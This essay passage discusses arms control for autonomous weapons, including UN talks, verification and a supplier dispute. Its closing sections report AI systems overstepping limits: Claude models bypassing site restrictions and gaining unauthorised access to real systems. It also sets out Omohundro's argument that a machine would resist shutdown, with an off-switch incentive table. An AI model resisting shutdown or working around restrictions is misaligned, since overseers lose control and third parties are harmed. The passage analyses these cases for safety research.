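They concluded that a rule targeting the technology might be ineffective, because the hardware and software would keep improving regardless of any law on weapons.

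Technology that has both peaceful and military uses is a serious difficulty for the Berlin proposal to stop development, but much less of one for a limit on use. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the same problem with chlorine, which purifies drinking water and also kills people, by basing its rules on the intended use of the gas. A treaty could likewise let engineers build any vehicle but forbid armies to let it select people as targets. The smart landmine and the gliding bomb would then be fairly easy to classify by whether they were set to attack people or vehicles.

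Regulated use would leave the weapons legal but limit the conditions of their use through national policy, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. The Pentagon took this course in its 2012 directive. An army can adopt such limits at once, without waiting for its rivals, and adjust them as the machines improve, but it can also relax them without anyone else's consent.

### Why biologists obeyed the Asilomar rules

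Marchant and colleagues doubted that a formal treaty was practical in the short term, because treaties take years to negotiate and are hard to amend, while the technology keeps changing. They looked instead to *soft law*, meaning codes, guidelines and declarations that state norms without legal force.

Their most successful example was a meeting on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Molecular biologists held it in February 1975 at Asilomar, the conference centre where the AAAI panel later met. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. The biologists agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice for the safest experiments to sealed rooms for the riskiest, and to put off a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their work into guidelines for everyone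 it funded. Scientists around the world largely complied, including many whom the guidelines did not bind.

Biologists had good reasons to comply. The people who wrote the rules ran laboratories themselves, so the rules were workable. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withdraw a grant. Most experiments could go ahead with more precautions, so a biologist who complied lost some time and money but not a career. The researchers would also have been among the first to fall ill if something had escaped. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the risks were lower than feared, which made the rules easier to put up with in the meantime.

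Few of these conditions hold for armed robots. Engineers could write a workable code, and a funder could enforce it, but in the United States the main funders were DARPA and the armed forces, which wanted the weapons. The people at risk would be foreign soldiers and civilians who had no part in writing the rules. A state that limits its weapons also has to worry about being attacked by a state that doesn't, a risk that biologists who followed the guidelines didn't face from other laboratories. Soft law for weapons therefore has to rely more on states' wish to reassure each other.

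Marchant and colleagues described several ways to govern armed robots. A code of conduct is the quickest to produce, and people may learn more from the discussion needed to write one than from the finished text. But anyone can write a code, and none has authority over the others. In synthetic biology, three bodies, including the US government, had proposed competing security codes. Governments could also share information about their robots or declare a limited moratorium on deploying them.

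Countries can coordinate their national rules without a treaty. The Australia Group, then 41 countries, keeps a common list of materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each member controls its own exports of those items, but none is legally obliged to. A similar list for autonomous weapons might cover certain sensors and targeting programs, though listing every useful camera and chip would cover much of the electronics industry.

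A *framework convention* lies between soft law and an ordinary treaty. States first agree only to meet regularly and study a problem, then add binding protocols when they are ready. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed few firm duties, but two years later its members added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage ozone. This approach draws in hesitant states because signing commits them to very little. It worked for ozone partly because industry found substitutes for the chemicals, which armies may be unable to do for weapons that react faster than people.

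Soft law developed, but not especially quickly. In 2019 the states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 states endorsed, though Russia and China did not. It called for legal reviews, training and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon already required most of these measures.

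### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

The UN talks have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Marchant and colleagues had suggested it as a possible framework for rules on armed robots. They thought campaigners' most effective argument would be that such robots violate the convention's ban on unnecessary suffering, but noted that some robotics experts would deny that robots cause any. The convention also covers weapons with indiscriminate effects, which seems a much better basis for the argument, since the main complaint is that these machines may shoot the wrong people.

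CCW members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts that began work in 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a protocol. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions don't bind anyone. Supporters of new rules have used it to show how many states agree with them. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total for October 2026. These are large majorities, but they have hardly changed in three years, and voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than signing a treaty.

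The Geneva talks made some progress on 5 September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition partly answered the old complaint that nobody could say what a treaty would cover. States then had to decide whether to begin negotiating at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, a week-long meeting in November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes a video message in which Secretary-General António Guterres urged the delegates towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

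JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out the main positions:

- Seven states sought a binding protocol: Brazil, Mexico and Panama in Latin America, Austria, Belgium and Ireland in Europe, and New Zealand. The campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms.
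- Russia maintained that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and raised objections to the procedure.

The seven wanted a treaty negotiated within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Russia's objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

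The convention's 128 members ended their talks on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, they told the group of experts to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the group has drafted it. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross committee that had once proposed the medical criteria for weapons, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a deadline and an agreed definition to work from, but Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

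Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as complaining that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Marchant and colleagues had the same worry in 2011, citing David Collingridge's observation that regulators know too little about a technology before people use it and find it too entrenched to control afterwards. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet in wide use, so there may still be time to regulate them.

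Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Landmine campaigners took that route after the CCW produced only limited rules on mines in 1996. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a complete ban in December 1997. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could probably draft one quickly this way, since no participating state could veto it. The United States, Russia and Israel would very likely stay out, and the treaty would then bind mostly states that were not planning to build the most advanced of these weapons.

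## Whether owners, rivals and the machines would keep to the limits

A state that signs a treaty on autonomous weapons may secretly break it, and a state that refuses to sign may put pressure on the others to leave. The usual argument that limits on armed machines can't last has four steps:

1. A limit makes a weapon less effective, for example by making it wait for a person's approval.
2. A rival whose weapons have no such limit gains an advantage.
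3. The limit is in the software, which the rival can change unseen after an inspection.
4. Neither side can trust the other, so both drop the limit.

Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, accepted much of this, although he was arguing for arms control. He wrote that vulnerable radio links and slow human decisions were already pushing armies towards autonomy. He expected that uncrewed weapons would eventually beat crewed ones in most encounters, and that states at war would then have to field autonomous weapons or accept "a severe military disadvantage". But he warned that if every state pursued this advantage, all of them might end up worse off than if none had.

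A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to require human approval for every attack, and each scores the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A drops the limit | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by dropping the limit, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and score 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't help, because each state still does better by breaking it. But the result depends on the scores, which are not the same for every limit.

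### What a limit costs its owner

Some limits benefit the army that adopts them. Patriot crews would have welcomed a limit that spared friendly aircraft, and the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, partly because it might have attacked the wrong target. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever its rivals do. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though the agreement provided for no inspections.

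Limits that protect foreign civilians are harder to sustain, because they hamper the army and mostly benefit other people. The army still gains something, since allies may close their bases to a force that kills their citizens. Other limits would put the army at a serious disadvantage in battle. Altmann (2010), in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, wanted remotely controlled weapons to destroy themselves if they lost contact with their operators. This would stop a lost drone from attacking anybody, but an enemy with a jammer could then destroy a whole fleet.

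The second step, that a rival gains, is often true, as the jamming in Ukraine has shown. The likely gain also affects who is willing to negotiate. Sparrow thought that the United States had little reason to discuss limits in 2009 because it was so far ahead, but that its lead might shrink within two or three decades. Jürgen Altmann expected other states to follow if the American programme succeeded, according to British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010). They did, and Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The United States still opposed binding rules in November 2026, so losing its near-monopoly has not yet changed its position as Sparrow hoped.

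Some advantages also endanger the state that has them. Sparrow worried about armed craft that could wait for long periods just outside another country's airspace or waters. That country would have very little time to judge whether an attack had begun, and might send its own machines to follow the craft. An accident between the two groups could start a war that neither government wanted. He proposed limits on the range of uncrewed weapons and the length of their missions. If armies refused, states could forbid armed craft within a certain distance of other countries in peacetime, or at least limit the destructive power of those with a long range. Because both sides would benefit from such limits, they would be easier to keep than a rule that mostly protects somebody else.

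### What an inspector can see

Sparrow thought software made inspection especially difficult. Two weapons with the same engines, sensors and guns may have very different abilities because they run different programs. Engineers can develop a new program in simulation, without touching the weapon, and install it later. JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, adds that crews can sometimes swap the weapons a drone carries, so an inspection shows only what the drone can do at the time.

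A requirement for human approval before a drone fires is one of the limits on intended use that Marchant and colleagues considered exceptionally hard to verify. An army would probably not let a rival's inspector read the drone's software, because it would reveal how to defeat the drone. Even if an inspector did read it and confirmed that the drone could not fire without an operator's approval, the army could install a version without that limit the next day.

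Sparrow's limits on range and deployment avoid much of this trouble. A drone that can cross an ocean needs large wings and fuel tanks, and satellites can photograph the airfield where it is based. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe worked in a similar way. It capped the number of combat aircraft, which its negotiators deliberately defined to include aircraft without a pilot, and inspectors could visit bases to count them. But Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023, so a limit that inspectors can easily check may still fail for political reasons.

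Limits on use are easier to check after an attack than before it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, acknowledged the usual worry that a violator may gain an advantage in war, and looked for ways to check compliance. Altmann later argued that secure records could help prove that people had controlled an attack. A simple version could work as follows:

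1. The army stores the sensor images, messages and operator's commands from every attack.
2. A computer calculates a short code, called a *hash*, from the whole record. Anyone who alters the record afterwards will get a different hash.
3. The army immediately sends the hash, but not the record, to an international body.
4. If another state later complains about the attack, the army hands over the record, and the body checks that it still produces the same hash.

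If armies record an operator's approval of each attack, nobody has to inspect the weapon's software, and an army can keep its secrets unless there is a complaint. However, the record doesn't show whether the operator had time to think before approving the attack. An army could also leave an illegal attack out of its records, and the victims would then have to show who carried it out.

It is difficult in practice to establish whether operators have kept to the limits. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, according to an article in Lawfare. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but accepted that Turkish systems were capable of it. If the operators had been required to keep records, investigators could at least have asked for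 them, and a missing record would have counted against the operators.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, thought that records, routine inspections and national intelligence services would together make cheating a bad bet. Whether they were right depends on what a cheat stands to gain. If *G* is the gain from cheating undetected, *L* the loss if others find out, and *p* the chance that they do, cheating is a bad bet when pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L).

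In the example above, a state that cheats undetected goes from 3 to 4. If its rival finds out and drops the limit too, the state falls to 2. *G* and *L* are then both 1, so a detection rate above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If sanctions raise the loss to 3, 25 per cent is enough. But if a surprise attack could win a war, so that *G* is 9 and *L* is 1, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheats. Imperfect inspection can therefore deter cheating on many limits, but not on one whose secret removal might decide a war. Gubrud and Altmann called the military benefits of cheating "uncertain and hypothetical". That view is harder to maintain now that jamming has made autonomy so useful.

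### Bans that lasted and bans that failed

The last step in the argument is that suspicion makes everyone drop the limit. The history of arms control contains examples for and against this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how Syria, a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its membership rights. Other states did not respond by rebuilding their own arsenals. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared chemical stockpiles under inspection.

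The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing it. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but verified compliance has since declined.

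The closest precedent for a rule about human approval is probably the attempt to limit submarine warfare. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. To obey, a submarine usually had to surface, where even a lightly armed ship could sink it. Germany soon abandoned the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. They broke the rule openly, because obeying it was too great a disadvantage in a war that each side was afraid of losing.

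The argument against enforcement is therefore convincing for a rule that slows every attack in a long war between equal powers, but much weaker for limits on nuclear weapons, on exports or on where armed drones may patrol in peacetime. Altmann himself doubted that ordinary treaties could support very broad limits on research, because armed forces would resist the necessary inspections. He suggested that such limits might require a democratically controlled world authority with a monopoly on legitimate violence. If he was right, a ban on developing the technology is not achievable for now, but that is little reason to reject a ban on particular uses.

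### Whether a supplier can limit its customer

Within a country, a supplier may want a limit that its customer rejects. Software companies have more influence over their customers than most arms makers do, because they can train a model to refuse certain work and change it in later versions. They can also put limits in the contract, and in 2026 such limits brought Anthropic into conflict with the Pentagon.

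Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the facts from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such wording, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later an official ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

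Both the Pentagon and Anthropic had a reasonable case. Unlike a software company, a government can be voted out, and no commander wants to discover during a battle that a supplier's policy forbids an order. But "any lawful use" permits a great deal, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic's terms would have given someone outside the Pentagon a right to object.

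Courts have so far ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

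On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

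Under the appeals court's reasoning, if a supplier can enforce a limit by changing its model, a customer can treat that ability as a threat. But without that ability, the supplier has to rely on the customer's good faith, and it may have no way of seeing what an army does on its own networks.

Even if Anthropic won its case, the court could stop the government from punishing the company for its terms, but the Pentagon would not have to accept those terms or keep buying Claude. A supplier can keep its own product out of work it objects to, but the customer can still do that work unless every capable supplier refuses or Congress puts the limit into law. California's limits on driverless cars work better partly because a company can't escape them by switching to another supplier.

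### A machine with reasons of its own

The machine itself might also break the limit. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced machine might have its own reasons to do so, even with a harmless goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. It would win no more games if somebody switched it off, and would probably win fewer if somebody changed its goal. With more computing power, it could win more. A robot whose only goal is to win therefore has reasons to resist being switched off, to protect its goal and to acquire resources. Omohundro called these *drives*, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

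The difficulty is how to counteract them. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off tomorrow. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 900 wins. If it spends the time of one game disabling the switch, it can expect 999. The designers might try to fix this by giving it points for being switched off:

| Points for being switched off | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it disables the switch | What the robot prefers |
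|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 999 | To disable the switch |
| 500 | 950 | 999 | To disable the switch |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | To leave the switch alone |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 999 | To be switched off |

If being switched off earned the robot 2,000 points, it might misbehave so that its owner would switch it off. Only a figure close to 1,000 gives the right result, and the designers would have to recalculate it whenever the robot's prospects changed. They could instead forbid the robot to touch the switch, but it might then persuade somebody else to disable the switch, much as the softbot could get round its rule about files.

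The chess programs of 2008 did none of this, because they only calculated moves on a board and had no information about an off switch. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that can reason about its own situation and act on that reasoning. Few systems could do so when he wrote, but many of today's agents can. The argument applies most clearly to a machine that pursues one fixed goal far into the future, and it is not obvious that a language model does this.

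Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, went further in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), arguing that the designers of a machine able to improve itself had to get its aims right from the start. He thought such a machine might go from weak to extremely powerful very quickly, leaving little time to correct a mistake. He criticised an earlier proposal by Bill Hibbard to teach machines to value human happiness by learning from smiling faces, among other signs. He argued that a weak machine trained this way might please everyone by making people smile, but a very powerful one might satisfy the same goal by filling the world with tiny molecular pictures of smiles. Tests on the weak machine would not reveal the problem, and the powerful one would resist correction.

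Horvitz and Selman gave little argument for the AAAI panel's scepticism about a loss of control. They came closest when they mentioned the field's slow progress, and they added that some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Slow progress is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, whose argument depends on speed, but not to Omohundro, because a machine could resist being switched off without ever improving itself.

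In 2010, Altmann doubted that machines would match human judgement in war within one or two decades. But he thought that machines at or beyond the human level could bring "existential dangers", and that a general ban on developing them might be rational.

### Working around a restriction

Evidence about real machines has since accumulated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. It exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access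 for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

These cases were observed outside any experiment designed to find their cause, and several explanations fit them. Claude may have mistaken a restriction for a technical obstacle, not realising that somebody wanted it to stop. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks so heavily that Claude persisted when it knew it should not. It may also have reasoned much as Omohundro predicted, treating the restriction as something in the way of its goal. These explanations can overlap, and a model trained to finish tasks whatever the consequences might behave exactly like one that had worked out Omohundro's argument for itself.

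More serious incidents earlier in the year provide some further evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. They may therefore have acted as they did partly because they believed nothing was real.

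It explains a fifth incident less easily. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic fits to its generally released models, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a customer would see such behaviour.

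Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The October cases are consistent with that view, because none of the four kinds of behaviour involved avoiding shutdown or gathering resources for later. But Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation, and a model with long-term aims might also hide them during tests.

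To separate some of these possibilities, researchers could give a model a task that it can't finish without breaking a restriction, explain that the restriction is deliberate, and offer full credit for stopping and reporting the problem. A model that had merely misunderstood should stop. If it carried on, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation, but the researchers would still have to find out whether it was acting from habit or following a longer plan. The experiments on cheating suggest that clear instructions would stop many models but not all.

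On this evidence, the panel was too confident that machines would keep to their limits. The models' persistence partly supports Omohundro, though not his full list of drives. It supports Yudkowsky's conclusion less, because Anthropic could still correct its mistakes, and nothing in these cases suggests that the models tried to prevent it. However, he was writing about far more powerful machines, and the corrections were not always quick. One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant records. Anthropic later searched about 481 million, used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

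Anthropic suspended internet access, replacing a limit that depended on the model's judgement with one that did not, much as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. The suspension applies only to internal evaluations, and it makes them somewhat less like the work that agents do for customers. Many customers want agents precisely because they can use the internet, so a company that cut off that access would lose business to competitors that did not.
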